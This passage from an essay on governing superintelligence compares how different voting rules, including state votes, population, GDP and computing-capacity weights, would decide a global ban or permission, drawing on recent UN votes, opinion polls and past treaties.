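The United States would need five other founders for a major decision. If the other eight founders split their 15% equally, those six countries would have 61.4% of the votes and would need another 5.3 points from other countries. If all nine founders agreed, they would have 67%, just enough to outvote the rest of the world. Any four founders could block a major decision, including Canada, Australia, the Netherlands and New Zealand, which together have about 1% of the world's people.

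China could join but would not be a founder, because MacAskill assumes the United States wouldn't accept it as one. Even if China bought every share on sale, it would have only about 24% of the votes, too few to block anything. India would get about 0.9% without buying shares, while New Zealand, with five million people, would get 1.9% under an equal split. MacAskill concedes the membership is unrepresentative and unjust to most of humanity, but thinks it may be the only feasible way to put any international limits on American control.

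Those limits may be weaker than they appear, because the list of major decisions doesn't include starting a training run. The members would have to adopt a general safety policy by a two-thirds vote, but the United States could apparently decide alone to train a more powerful system within that policy. If such a system escaped before anyone chose to release it, the other founders' votes would come too late to stop it.

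The American share of the votes also rises when companies buy shares, because company shares carry no votes. If the two-thirds requirement counts votes rather than all shares, the United States would meet it exactly once companies held 22% of the shares, leaving 78% with votes. The founders' condition would still restrain it, but the draft treaty in the appendix omits that condition and, read literally, could let the United States amend the treaty by itself. This is probably an oversight in what Forethought describes as a work in progress, since one of MacAskill's main aims is to keep any single country from controlling superintelligence.

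Besides the votes, he proposes placing half of the project's data centres outside the United States and giving the leaders of every founding country access to switches that could shut the centres down. If technically possible, each founder would also hold part of an encrypted model, which nobody could use unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. A working switch would give New Zealand more power than its 1.9% of the votes would.

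The arrangement would be temporary, with a permanent one due within five years of the first human-level AI or by 2045, whichever came first. Intelsat's members reduced the American share when they replaced their interim rules. But if the project moved quickly from human-level AI to superintelligence, its most important decision might come while the United States still had its 52% share.

### Votes for people and output

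The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, a group of non-governmental organisations led by Rufo Guerreschi, at first wanted something much closer to a world constitutional convention. *Case for a much more Inclusive and Democratic Treaty-Making for AI*, which describes the initiative the Coalition grew from, proposes an assembly whose votes would initially depend on population and gross domestic product (GDP), but doesn't give a formula.

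At market exchange rates, the United States produces about 26% of the world's GDP, China 17% and India 4%. If GDP and population counted equally, averaging each country's shares of the two would give the United States about 15% of the votes, China 17% and India 11%. Under a two-thirds rule, the United States and China together would have 32%, just too little to block a decision, but they could block one with Japan's help. If GDP counted twice as much as population, the United States and China would have about 36%, enough to block a decision by themselves. The proposal doesn't specify how much weight GDP should have relative to population, so it leaves open whether the leading AI powers would have a joint veto.

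The initiative would count ratifications by state. *Can a global version of the 1786 Annapolis Convention lead to AI governance* proposes that the assembly's charter become binding once 65% of the participating states have ratified it, on the model of the American constitution. (The American founders actually required nine of thirteen states, or 69%.) If all 193 UN members took part, 126 ratifications would be enough, so neither AI power could stop the charter from taking effect, though either could refuse to obey it.

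The plan tries to solve this by making membership attractive. The participating states would build a joint AI laboratory costing more than $15 billion, and the first seven states to join would get temporary economic and political advantages. Rewarding states for joining early is a clever alternative to rewarding them for being ahead in AI, because a government can join early without building anything dangerous. But $15 billion is far less than American companies are spending, so a laboratory of that size probably wouldn't persuade the United States to join.

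| Decision | Who can pass it | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues: lift the ban or approve an inspection | The United States and China together | Either one |
| MacAskill: ordinary decisions | The United States alone | The United States alone |
| MacAskill: major decisions | Six founders, including the United States, with two-thirds of the votes | The United States, or any four founders |
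| The Coalition's assembly, if population and GDP count equally and two-thirds must agree | All the other states together, even without the United States and China | The United States, China and Japan together |

The Coalition itself has moved towards supporting a treaty led jointly by the United States and China. In *Introducing the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI*, Guerreschi (2025) wanted to give those two and other powerful states more say, but argued that the two couldn't define the treaty alone, because others would reject strict oversight they had no part in designing. By 2026 the Coalition was asking donors to fund a campaign for a jointly led treaty, and it described President Trump as the bottleneck. The earlier objection still seems right, though the change of strategy is understandable from a small group that thinks time is short.

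### What Trump and Xi have agreed

The United States and China spent part of 2026 testing how much they could settle between themselves. Their leaders discussed limits on AI in Beijing in May but signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the two sides held a formal dialogue on AI in September, even as Trump publicly rejected limits on AI.

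Xi then visited Washington, where he urged that AI stay under human control while Trump resisted restrictions (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). The two leaders agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. The White House said the leaders would call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". If that usage spread, a treaty banning "super intelligence" might appear to ban ordinary chatbots, so its drafters would need to define the term carefully.

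At their third summit, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The United States had tightened its controls on advanced AI chip sales to China just before they met. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the day after the summit that the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

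None of these reported agreements limits how powerful an AI system either country may build. They cover matters on which both sides lose little by agreeing, such as having a contact to call after an accident. They could still be a first step, since Scher and colleagues sketch a gradual path to their treaty in which joint declarations and secure channels between officials come well before any limits on training.

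The summits also show that a small group doesn't necessarily decide quickly. Only two governments took part, and they met three times in seven months without agreeing to any restriction on superintelligence. Companies in both countries can now keep building until their governments agree to stop them, whereas under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a ban would remain in force while the two governments disagreed.

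## How would the same votes come out under different rules?

The UN's recent votes on AI show how much the counting rule can matter, though they concerned much smaller questions than whether anyone may build superintelligence. In November 2026 the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions and includes all 193 members, approved a Russian draft resolution on AI governance. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports a vote of 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions.

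EconoTimes dates the vote to 25 November, but it must have taken place by the 24th in New York. The Russian newspaper Kommersant published its report, *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026), at 04:42 GMT on the 25th, when it was still the evening of the 24th there.

The draft would support an international scientific panel on AI and a regular meeting of governments called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both of which the Assembly created in 2025. According to RAPSI's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), a report by a Russian legal news agency, it would also affirm the UN's central role in coordinating the global discussion of AI, and call for transferring technology to poorer countries and strengthening "digital sovereignty". The draft was not about superintelligence, and it left out military uses of AI.

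Few of the reasons governments gave for their votes had much to do with the dangers of AI. The United States complained that the draft favoured particular technologies. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said the draft tried to influence a separate UN process before governments had properly discussed it there. How the 79 voted doesn't show whether they support or oppose superintelligence, but their votes are still useful for testing the rules.

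### One set of ballots, eight rules

With 79 votes for and 57 against, 136 states cast a vote that counts towards a majority. The draft won 79/136, or 58%.

| Rule | Votes needed | Result with 79 in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority of votes cast | 69 of 136 | Passes |
| Two-thirds of votes cast | 91 of 136 | Fails by 12 |
| 85% of votes cast | 116 of 136 | Fails by 37 |
| Majority of states voting or abstaining | 92 of 183 | Fails by 13 |
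| Majority of all members | 97 of 193 | Fails by 18 |
| Two-thirds of all members | 129 of 193 | Fails by 50 |
| Consensus | No formal objection | Fails |
| Unanimity | 193 of 193 | Fails |

The draft passes only under the rule the committee uses. The General Assembly's committees decide everything by a simple majority of the votes cast, but the full Assembly needs two-thirds for "important questions", which include recommendations on peace and security. If governments treated superintelligence as a security question, 58% would not be enough in the full Assembly.

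Russia could have reached two-thirds by persuading 12 of the 57 opponents to switch sides. If all 57 had still voted against, it would have needed 114 votes in favour, which meant winning over 35 of the 47 abstainers. Under this rule, winning over an opponent helps about three times as much as winning over an abstainer, because it removes a vote against as well as adding one in favour.

Under a rule that counts all members, abstaining or staying away has the same effect as voting no. This would apply to the ten states that stayed away, and even to a state like Zambia, which abstained because developing countries had no secured funding to take part properly in the second Global Dialogue.

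Kommersant, RAPSI and Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), a report by a Russian state news outlet, all give 42 abstentions rather than 47. The higher figure looks more likely because it brings the turnout to 183, the same as in the vote on sand and dust storms in that batch. Using the lower figure wouldn't change any result in the table. With 42 abstentions, a majority of the states voting or abstaining would be 90, and the draft would still fall short.

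### Counting the people behind the votes

To weight the votes by population, we need to know how China and India voted, since they have more than a third of the world's people. EconoTimes gives the positions of several dozen states but not of those two.

The identified opponents include the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, Switzerland, Norway and Paraguay. If all 27 EU members voted in line with Ireland's speech, they and these nine countries make up 36 of the 57 opponents and have about 13% of the world's people. On the other side are Russia, Cuba and Mexico, along with Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua, which Kommersant lists as co-sponsors. Those seven have about 4% of the world's people.

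The table below shows the results in five cases. It assumes that the remaining states voted so as to bring the totals to 79, 57 and 47, and that the supporters, opponents and abstainers among them have the same average population. The assumption about population is crude, because a few large countries such as Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil could easily make the averages differ.

| China | India | Yes votes as a share of votes cast, by population | Two-thirds rule |
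|---|---|---|---|
| For | For | 76% | Passes |
| For | Abstains | 69% | Passes |
| For | Against | 54% | Fails |
| Abstains | Abstains | 58% | Fails |
| Against | Against | 34% | Fails |

China may well have voted for the draft, since it belongs to a bloc that has repeatedly called for developing countries to have a fair part in governing AI. If China did vote for it, India's choice alone would move the result by 22 percentage points, enough to decide whether the draft reached two-thirds. In the actual vote, India's ballot counted as one of 136.

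The draft does much worse if abstainers' populations count in the total. If China voted in favour and India abstained, the countries supporting the draft would have about 69% of the votes cast, weighted by population, but only 44% of humanity.

### Counting money and chips

The results by GDP and by computing capacity are much easier to work out because the main opponents have large shares of both. The United States produces about 26% of the world's GDP at market exchange rates and the EU about 18%. Together with the other known opponents, they account for roughly 56%. Even if every other government had voted for the draft, it would have received only about 44% of the GDP-weighted vote.

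If votes were weighted by AI computing capacity, the United States alone would decide the outcome. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the capacity added since 2022 is in the United States, so the other 192 states together could have given the draft at most 28% of the weighted vote.

So the same draft wins 58% by state, can't exceed 44% by GDP or 28% by computing capacity, and could get almost any share by population. Russia's deputy ambassador to the UN, Dmitry Chumakov, told Sputnik that the draft's supporters wanted to build their digital future without a handful of states and corporations dictating to them. A rule that counted computing capacity would have let those states, and the states that host those corporations, decide that complaint.

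### When almost everyone agreed

Nine months earlier, the General Assembly had voted on the scientific panel's membership. It appointed 40 experts, who will publish an annual assessment of existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The vote was 117 to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained.

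The Assembly might well have made the appointments without a vote if the United States hadn't asked for one. The US representative called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 developing countries and China, said it regretted the call for a vote, and so did Mexico. Newsday reported that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had said the panel would let all member states take part on an equal footing regardless of their technological capacity. Under a consensus rule, the United States, the member with the greatest technological capacity, could have blocked the panel by itself.

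A third vote was more closely related to dangerous AI. In 2025 the Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of building AI into the systems that control nuclear weapons (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*). The vote was 118 to 9, with Russia and France among those voting against.

| Rule | Scientific panel (117–2) | AI and nuclear weapons (118–9) | Russian draft (79–57) |
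|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of votes cast | Passes with 98% | Passes with 93% | Fails with 58% |
| Majority of all members | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Two-thirds of all members | Fails by 12 | Fails by 11 | Fails by 50 |
| Veto for the Security Council's five permanent members | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Unanimity | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The panel won 98% of the votes cast but would have failed under a rule that required support from two-thirds of all members. Only two states opposed it, while 72 took no part. Some probably had no delegate in the room, and others may have preferred not to choose between the United States and everyone else. A global verdict would surely draw a better turnout than a list of appointments. Still, if the rule counted all members, opponents could do much to block a proposal by persuading small delegations to miss the vote.

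Some members may not be allowed to vote. Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a state loses its vote in the Assembly once it owes as much as its contributions for the previous two years. At the same meeting, the Assembly noted that Ghana, Togo, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines had paid enough to get below that limit. If a treaty on superintelligence adopted the same penalty but still calculated the required majority from all members, a poor state's loss of its vote would have the same effect as a vote against every proposal.

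If votes had been weighted by GDP, the panel would probably have won a simple majority. The EU and China, which both spoke warmly of the panel or its future work, together produce about 35% of world output, compared with 26% for the United States. A two-thirds majority would have been harder, because supporters would have needed 52% of world output, or 70% of everything produced outside the United States, and some of the 72 missing states may have been large economies. If votes had been weighted by computing capacity, the United States' vote alone would have been enough to defeat the panel.

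### Who proposes it matters too

The European Union welcomed the panel in a February speech that Canada, Australia, Norway and Switzerland joined. In November all of them opposed a draft that supported the same panel. Support among the states that cast a vote fell from 98% to 58%, although none of these governments seems to have changed its mind about whether the panel should exist.

The text around it had changed, and a different country had written it. According to RAPSI, critics had accused Russia of setting up parallel negotiations, quoting selectively from the co-chairs' summary of the first Global Dialogue and paying too much attention to open-source technology. Russia says it removed the most contentious passages and never meant to split the consensus. Its opponents evidently didn't think those changes were enough.

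Governments at the UN often base their votes on which countries are involved in a proposal. Ukraine supported the scientific panel but abstained because Russia had nominated one of the 40 experts. Ukraine said this expert helped to manage a leading state-owned bank. The United States opposed the November text on sand and dust storms because it mentioned meetings held in Tehran. If Russia proposed banning superintelligence, or the United States proposed permitting it, some governments would base their votes on who sponsored the proposal.

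This makes it risky to predict a global verdict from any of these ballots. It also weakens the case for treating governments' votes as independent evidence about safety, since two governments with the same view of the evidence could vote differently because they have different allies. A text proposed jointly by the United States and China, or by a group of smaller states from several regions, might avoid some of these problems.

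### How people might vote

Opinion surveys offer a rough idea of how a worldwide referendum might go, but most ask about AI in general rather than superintelligence. For *How People Around the World View AI*, the Pew Research Center (2025) asked more than 28,000 adults in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In the median country, 34% were mainly concerned, 16% mainly excited and 42% equally both. About half of Americans and Italians were mainly concerned, compared with 16% of South Koreans.

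Pew's survey included India but not China. A median across countries also gives Greece the same weight as India, so it is closer to counting states than counting people.

The polling company Ipsos found a more favourable mood in 2024 with a different question, which Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* reprints. It asked nearly 24,000 people in 32 countries, including China and India, whether products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks.

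| Country | Share who saw more benefits than drawbacks, 2024 |
|---|---|
| China | 83% |
| Indonesia | 80% |
| Thailand | 77% |
| Canada | 40% |
| United States | 39% |
| Netherlands | 36% |

Ipsos conducts most of its interviews online and warns that its respondents in countries such as China and India are more urban, better educated and richer than the general population. The votes of a farmer in Bihar and a programmer in Bangalore would count equally in a referendum, but the farmer is much less likely to be surveyed.

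### Liking AI is not a vote for superintelligence

The Ipsos respondents were judging AI products that already exist, so their answers don't show that Asia would vote to build superintelligence and the West would vote against it. Someone who uses AI to translate letters or check a medical symptom can believe that it does more good than harm and still not want a system that nobody could switch off. If half of the 83% in China who liked AI products voted against superintelligence, along with everyone who disliked those products, only about 41% would vote for it.

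The inference also fails in the other direction. A person might think today's AI does more harm than good because it floods the internet with rubbish and threatens her job, and still vote for superintelligence because her child has an incurable disease.

Polls that ask about superintelligence directly are more useful. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults and found that 64% thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5% supported the current fast, unregulated development. The institute campaigns for a prohibition, so there is reason to look closely at its wording, but a poll for ControlAI, another campaign group, had a similar result. YouGov asked 2,344 British adults in January 2025, and 60% favoured outlawing AI that is smarter than humans.

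The American figure of 64% combines people who say "not until it's safe" with people who say "never." Both groups would refuse permission today, but the first could change sides if researchers found a convincing proof of safety. If the 64% were split equally between the two groups, at most 68% of Americans could then support permission. That is just above two-thirds, and it would require a yes vote from everyone outside the "never" group.

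The result can also depend on whether the total includes undecided adults. If 64% of all adults supported a ban and the 10% with no view didn't vote, the ban would have a two-thirds majority of votes cast (71%) but not of all adults.

Americans and Britons together are only about 5% of humanity, so these polls can't show how a world referendum would turn out, but they allow a simple calculation. Suppose 64% of people everywhere outside China and India supported a ban. It would win a simple majority of the world's people if just 24% of Chinese and Indian voters agreed, but it would need 72% of them to win two-thirds. A ban could therefore pass by simple majority despite losing badly in the two largest countries, but to reach two-thirds it would need more support there than it has in the United States.

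### From rule to outcome

The table below combines these results for a vote held now, before anyone has shown that superintelligence would be safe. "Data" marks outcomes that follow from polls, recorded votes or measured shares, and "assumption" marks outcomes that depend on a guess about how people or governments would vote. The middle column gives the outcome under a permission rule, and the last column gives the outcome under a prohibition rule.

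| Who votes, and the threshold | Vote on allowing it | Vote on forbidding it |
|---|---|---|
| Americans, simple majority | Forbidden (data) | Forbidden (data) |
| Americans, two-thirds of all adults | Forbidden (data) | Allowed, narrowly (data) |
| All people, simple majority | Forbidden (assumption) | Forbidden (assumption) |
| All people, two-thirds | Forbidden (assumption) | Too close to call (assumption) |
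| States equally, simple majority | Unknown | Unknown |
| States equally, two-thirds | Forbidden (assumption) | Allowed (assumption) |
| GDP, two-thirds | Forbidden (assumption) | Allowed (assumption) |
| AI computing capacity, two-thirds | Allowed (assumption) | Allowed (assumption) |
| All states, unanimity or consensus | Forbidden (data) | Allowed (data) |

The American rows use poll results as if they were votes, which gives the poll more weight than it deserves. The rows for all people are based on the assumption that opinion elsewhere is similar to American opinion, or at least that China and India are not overwhelmingly in favour of building superintelligence.

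For states voting equally, the table assumes that governments would divide about as evenly as they did over the Russian draft. Whichever side had the 58%, neither would reach two-thirds, so the default would decide. Under a simple majority the larger side would win, but the UN votes don't show which side that would be.

The GDP row assumes that the United States would want to permit building and that China and the EU would not. China and the EU have about 35% of world output, just enough to block permission. A ban would need the support of states with two-thirds of world output, which is 90% of everything produced outside the United States, so the other states would have to be almost unanimous to pass one against American opposition. If the EU sided with the United States instead, a ban could not pass, but permission would still need more support.

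The row for unanimity and consensus is based less directly on data. Even the scientific panel, which can only write reports, drew two votes against it, and a binding decision on superintelligence would hardly draw fewer.

Computing capacity is the only basis in the table that would allow building whether the vote was on permitting it or banning it. The United States alone has 72% of that capacity, which is more than two-thirds, so its government could pass any permission and block any ban. The result assumes that it would use its votes to let its companies build. This is likely but not certain, given that it told the Assembly in February that the UN should not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will determine economic and strategic competition. If it did vote that way, it would be voting for something that nearly two-thirds of the Americans polled did not want.

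### How far could opinion move?

Attitudes to AI can change by several percentage points in a couple of years. Between 2022 and 2024, the share of people who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose by ten points in Germany and France, eight in Canada and Britain, and four in the United States, according to the *AI Index Report 2025*. These shifts happened without a referendum campaign, in which heavy spending by both sides might move opinion further.

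If American support for a ban moved ten points from 64%, to either 54% or 74%, the ban would still win a simple majority and still miss an 85% threshold. But under a two-thirds rule, a gain of three points would turn defeat into victory, and three points is close to the margin of error in a survey of 2,000 people.

Opinion on superintelligence may also be less settled than opinion on AI products, because nobody has used superintelligence. A serious accident with an advanced model could push support for a ban well above two-thirds within weeks. A cure for a common cancer that everyone credited to AI could reduce it as sharply, even if the cure came from a narrow system that had no bearing on whether superintelligence would be safe.

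Ballot wording could change how people vote without changing their views. A voter who thinks developers should wait for proof of safety could vote yes to "Should superintelligence be forbidden until it is proven safe?" and no to "Should superintelligence be forbidden?" Both proposals would stop a company from building superintelligence tomorrow, but the 64% in the American poll is evidence of support only for the first.

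## Which rules would the losing side accept as fair?

A government can think a rule fair without accepting a defeat under it, and it can comply with a verdict it doesn't accept. Suppose the world's people ban superintelligence in a vote that requires a two-thirds majority. The US government might think the rule fair, reject the result because several dictatorships ran dishonest ballots, and still close its data centres because it feared Chinese sabotage. A government with no AI industry might think the rule unfair and comply anyway, since it would have nothing to close.

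Compliance also requires more of some losers than of others. A ban would require the AI-developing nations to give up something they are already doing, while permission would only require its opponents not to interfere, because a developer doesn't need their help to build. But those opponents think superintelligence might kill them, so they may find defeat harder to accept.

### Losers want a bigger majority

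Arnesen (2019), in *How turnout majority size and outcome affect whether citizens think the result*, describes an experiment he and three colleagues ran in Norway. They asked respondents whether the government should follow the result of a referendum on EU membership, and varied the turnout, the size of the majority and whether the respondent's own side had won. The share who said yes ranged from a quarter to nearly everyone, depending on the combination.

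Losers were much less likely than winners to think the government should follow the result, whatever the turnout or the size of the majority. They also needed a larger majority than winners did before they would accept it. Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, took the opposite view after narrowly winning a constitutional referendum in 2017, saying it didn't matter whether a team won 1–0 or 5–0.

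A large majority leaves fewer losers and makes each of them more willing to accept the result. Suppose 95% of winners accept the result whatever the margin, while 25% of losers accept a narrow defeat and 50% accept a heavy one. If the vote is 51 to 49, about 61% of the population accepts the result. If it is 80 to 20, 86% does, and most of that improvement comes from having fewer losers.

Later experiments suggest that this isn't peculiar to Norway. *Beyond the Ballot* (Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues, 2024) found that both the margin and the turnout consistently affected whether people in seven European countries thought a result legitimate. *The Wiggle Room of Majority Rule* (Arnesen), which reports related experiments with 17,956 people in six countries, found that people need more persuading to accept an unwanted change than an unwanted status quo.

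That finding supports a higher bar for permitting superintelligence than for refusing it, if people see a world without superintelligence as the status quo. But building it is legal today, so each side could see losing as a change to the status quo.

These experiments varied the size of the winning majority, not the size the rule required. Under a two-thirds rule, a proposal with 60% support fails, and the losers outnumber the winners. The Norwegian results don't show whether that 60% would accept defeat by the other 40%.

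In Scotland's 1979 referendum on creating an assembly, 51.6% voted yes, but the law also required support from 40% of the whole electorate, and the yes votes amounted to only 33%. The assembly didn't go ahead. Supporters complained that they had been cheated, but they complied, and 74% voted yes in a second referendum without that requirement in 1997. They were able to wait 18 years for a parliament, but someone who expected superintelligence to cure their fatal illness could not wait that long. If a ban on superintelligence failed in the same way, there might be no second vote.

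Losers would probably be less accepting when the stakes are higher, but none of these experiments tested that or asked about AI. A country that leaves the EU can apply to rejoin, and few people expect to die because of the result, so someone who would accept a 52% vote to leave might not accept a 52% vote to run a risk of extinction.

### Rules that favour one's own country

People also judge international rules partly by what their own country would gain. Ghassim, Koenig-Archibugi and Cabrera, in *Public opinion on institutional designs for the United Nations*, surveyed 7,610 people in Argentina, China, India, Russia, Spain and the United States in 2019. Each respondent chose between versions of the UN that differed on nine features, including who has a veto, how countries share out the votes and whether decisions bind everyone. Because the features varied separately, the researchers could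 estimate how much each one affected the choices.

The least popular option in all six countries was to make decisions binding only on states that accepted them voluntarily. This is encouraging for a global verdict, though people may be less supportive of binding decisions after one has gone against them. The respondents came from online panels that people choose to join and were matched to each country's population by age, gender and region.

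Views on vetoes plainly reflected self-interest. Democracy Without Borders' *International survey*, a summary by one of the researchers, reports that people in China, Russia and the United States on average wanted their governments to keep their vetoes in the Security Council, while people in the other three countries were significantly less supportive. Respondents on average still didn't want to abolish vetoes outright, according to Good Authority's *Global citizens want a stronger and more democratic United Nations*, an article by the three researchers. People in both groups of countries supported giving vetoes to other major countries. An Indian who objects to America's veto may therefore object mainly because India doesn't have one.

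A larger survey, *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?* (Ghassim and Pauli, 2024), tested support for different kinds of world government among more than 42,000 people in 17 countries. Democracy Without Borders, which campaigns for a more democratic UN, reports vast support for a democratic world government that deals with global issues in every country except the United States. That exception is especially important because most of the world's AI computing capacity is in the United States.

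Officials and other influential people may be less self-interested than this suggests. In *The Legitimacy of International Institutions among Rising and Established Powers*, Tallberg and Verhaegen used interviews with 722 politicians, civil servants, business leaders, journalists, academics and campaigners in Brazil, Germany, the Philippines, Russia, South Africa and the United States. The interviewees rated their confidence in eight international institutions on a four-point scale.

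If people judged institutions by their own state's influence, confidence should have been highest in the countries with the most formal say. That pattern held well for the International Criminal Court and moderately well for the IMF, the World Bank, the World Health Organization and the UN climate convention. It held poorly for the Security Council, the G20 and the World Trade Organization. When Tallberg and Verhaegen compared individuals and controlled for other factors, people who thought their state had more influence were no more confident in the institution. People were more confident in an institution when they thought it was more democratic, effective and fair.

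This is good evidence that extra votes don't automatically create goodwill, but it is weaker evidence about losing, because people can have confidence in the IMF as a whole and still reject a particular decision against their own country. The direction of causation is also uncertain, since people may call an institution fair because they already like it. Experiments help with the question of causation. Dellmuth and Tallberg gave people in four countries information about the procedures and performance of seven international organisations, and both kinds of information changed how legitimate people thought the organisations were.

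A fair rule may do less to persuade the losers when people have already taken sides on the subject. *Can institutional reforms improve the legitimacy of international organizations* reports that the institution's qualities mattered for confidence in the Security Council and the IMF, but that attitudes to the UN climate convention more likely depended on existing beliefs. If superintelligence became as divisive as climate change, even a very fair rule might win over very few of the losers.

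### What officials expect

People who work with international organisations see a trade-off between legitimacy and results. In *Who performs better?*, Panke, Polat and Hohlstein (2022) found, from a survey covering 49 organisations, that most features that raised an organisation's legitimacy rating did not raise its problem-solving rating. Regional membership and access for outside groups raised legitimacy ratings, while an independent secretariat raised problem-solving ratings. Genuine discussion among diplomats raised both. Forethought adds that respondents rated organisations that decide by consensus as worse at solving problems.

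The most direct study of compliance is Tokhi, Binder and Ebetürk's *How Do International Organizations Elicit Compliance?* (2024). They described organisations with different features to more than 900 officials at 35 international organisations and asked how far member states would comply. Officials expected more compliance if all members could take part in decisions than if the procedure favoured powerful states. They also expected more if the organisation could punish violators materially, for example with fines, than if it could only damage their reputations. Stronger monitoring and outside expertise did not by themselves raise expected compliance.

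These are officials' predictions, and people who run international organisations may well overrate the value of fair procedures. The study also compared broad participation with domination by the powerful, so it can't show whether governments would comply more readily with a two-thirds majority's decision than with a simple majority's. Still, officials expected both fairness and punishment to matter, which suggests a treaty on superintelligence shouldn't rely on either alone.

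### The seabed and the bomb

Governments' past conduct is better evidence than predictions of which rules a losing side would accept. In 1982 a UN conference adopted the Convention on the Law of the Sea by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The convention set up an International Seabed Authority to control mining of the deep seabed, which it calls the common heritage of mankind. The United States voted against the convention. President Reagan accepted most of it but rejected the seabed rules, partly because he thought they gave the United States too little influence and could let other states adopt amendments binding it without its consent.

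Mining companies with the necessary technology came mostly from rich countries, but by 1993 almost all the states that had ratified were developing countries. Governments therefore revised the seabed rules in 1994. The Authority's Council has 36 members, and important decisions that fail to reach consensus need two-thirds of the votes. Under the revised rules, a majority in any one of four groups, or chambers, can also block them, so three states in a chamber of four can stop the other 33. Three of the chambers have four members each: major consumers of the minerals, major investors in seabed mining, and major exporters. The fourth is made up of developing countries.

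The revision won over most of the objectors. Germany, Japan, France and the United Kingdom joined within a few years. The United States signed the new agreement in 1994, but the Senate has never approved it. In 2012, 34 senators declared their opposition, just enough to deny the treaty the two-thirds majority it needed.

Forethought overstates the role of the voting rule when it attributes the American absence to the Authority's refusal to adopt weighted voting. President Clinton's government thought the revised rules good enough to sign. Many of the senators objected to giving an international body any power over American mining, and extra votes would hardly have satisfied them. The United States is still not a member, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining in international waters under a 1980 American law. A mining company applied within a week.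 The Authority maintains that only it can license such mining.

Better voting rules can bring in reluctant states, but possibly not the United States. A ban on superintelligence could not work without it, although the seabed mining regime can.

The treaty banning nuclear weapons is an even clearer case. In July 2017 a UN conference adopted it by 122 votes to 1. The Netherlands voted against, Singapore abstained, and all nine nuclear-armed states stayed away. The treaty took effect in 2021, after 50 states had ratified it, but it binds only those that join, and no nuclear-armed state has joined. The United States, Britain and France announced on the day of the vote that they did not intend ever to join.

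The United States, Britain and France boycotted the talks on the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons and said that it ignored the security problems that made nuclear deterrence necessary. Because they objected to the ban itself, raising the threshold from two-thirds to 90% would not have changed their minds. The treaty would also still have passed, since it won 99% of the votes cast. Only a veto might have persuaded them to take part, and they would have used it to block the ban. A majority can adopt a treaty against superintelligence in the same way, but if the developers stay out, the treaty will only state the position of everyone else.

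### Staying in a club with unfair rules

States can comply for decades with rules they consider unfair, as they have at the IMF and the World Bank. Poorer members complain that weighted votes leave them underrepresented, that IMF loans come with overly strict conditions, and that World Bank lending favours countries on good terms with its creditors. According to Forethought, developing countries campaigned against weighted voting more generally in the 1960s and 1970s.

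Yet nearly every country belongs to both organisations. Membership gives access to loans, and a government that dislikes a decision can leave. The Loop's *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations* explains that Western powers offered this right to leave when they founded the IMF, to attract weaker states that feared the majority would use its votes against them. An adviser to the US State Department reasoned that weighted voting could harm small nations less because they could withdraw.

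The right to leave the treaty wouldn't protect anyone from superintelligence. If Kenya lost a vote and withdrew, Kenyans would face the same danger as before. But if a state developing superintelligence lost a vote on a ban, it could withdraw and be free to build. The right to leave made weighted voting tolerable at the IMF, but here it would help the states that least need protection.

Unfair weights can also lead members to create rival institutions. In 2010 the IMF's members agreed to shift about six percentage points of the votes towards emerging economies, but the US Congress took five years to approve the change. By then China had organised the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, a development bank that opened in 2016 and also uses weighted votes. Forethought notes that Britain joined with about 3% of the votes and the Netherlands with about 1%, so even rich countries will accept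 a small share when votes follow contributions. Some developing countries likewise supported weighted voting in development banks while opposing it elsewhere.

Poorer states would probably resist a formula based on GDP or computing capacity even more strongly than they resist the IMF's. The IMF's largest contributors have a reasonable claim to more say over lending because they supplied more of the money. That argument doesn't apply to a vote on superintelligence, because that vote concerns people's lives, which no state contributes on behalf of the others.

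### When nobody can force the losers

Most voting theory assumes that somebody enforces the result. Maggi and Morelli (2003), in *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, drop that assumption and ask which rules sovereign states would still obey.

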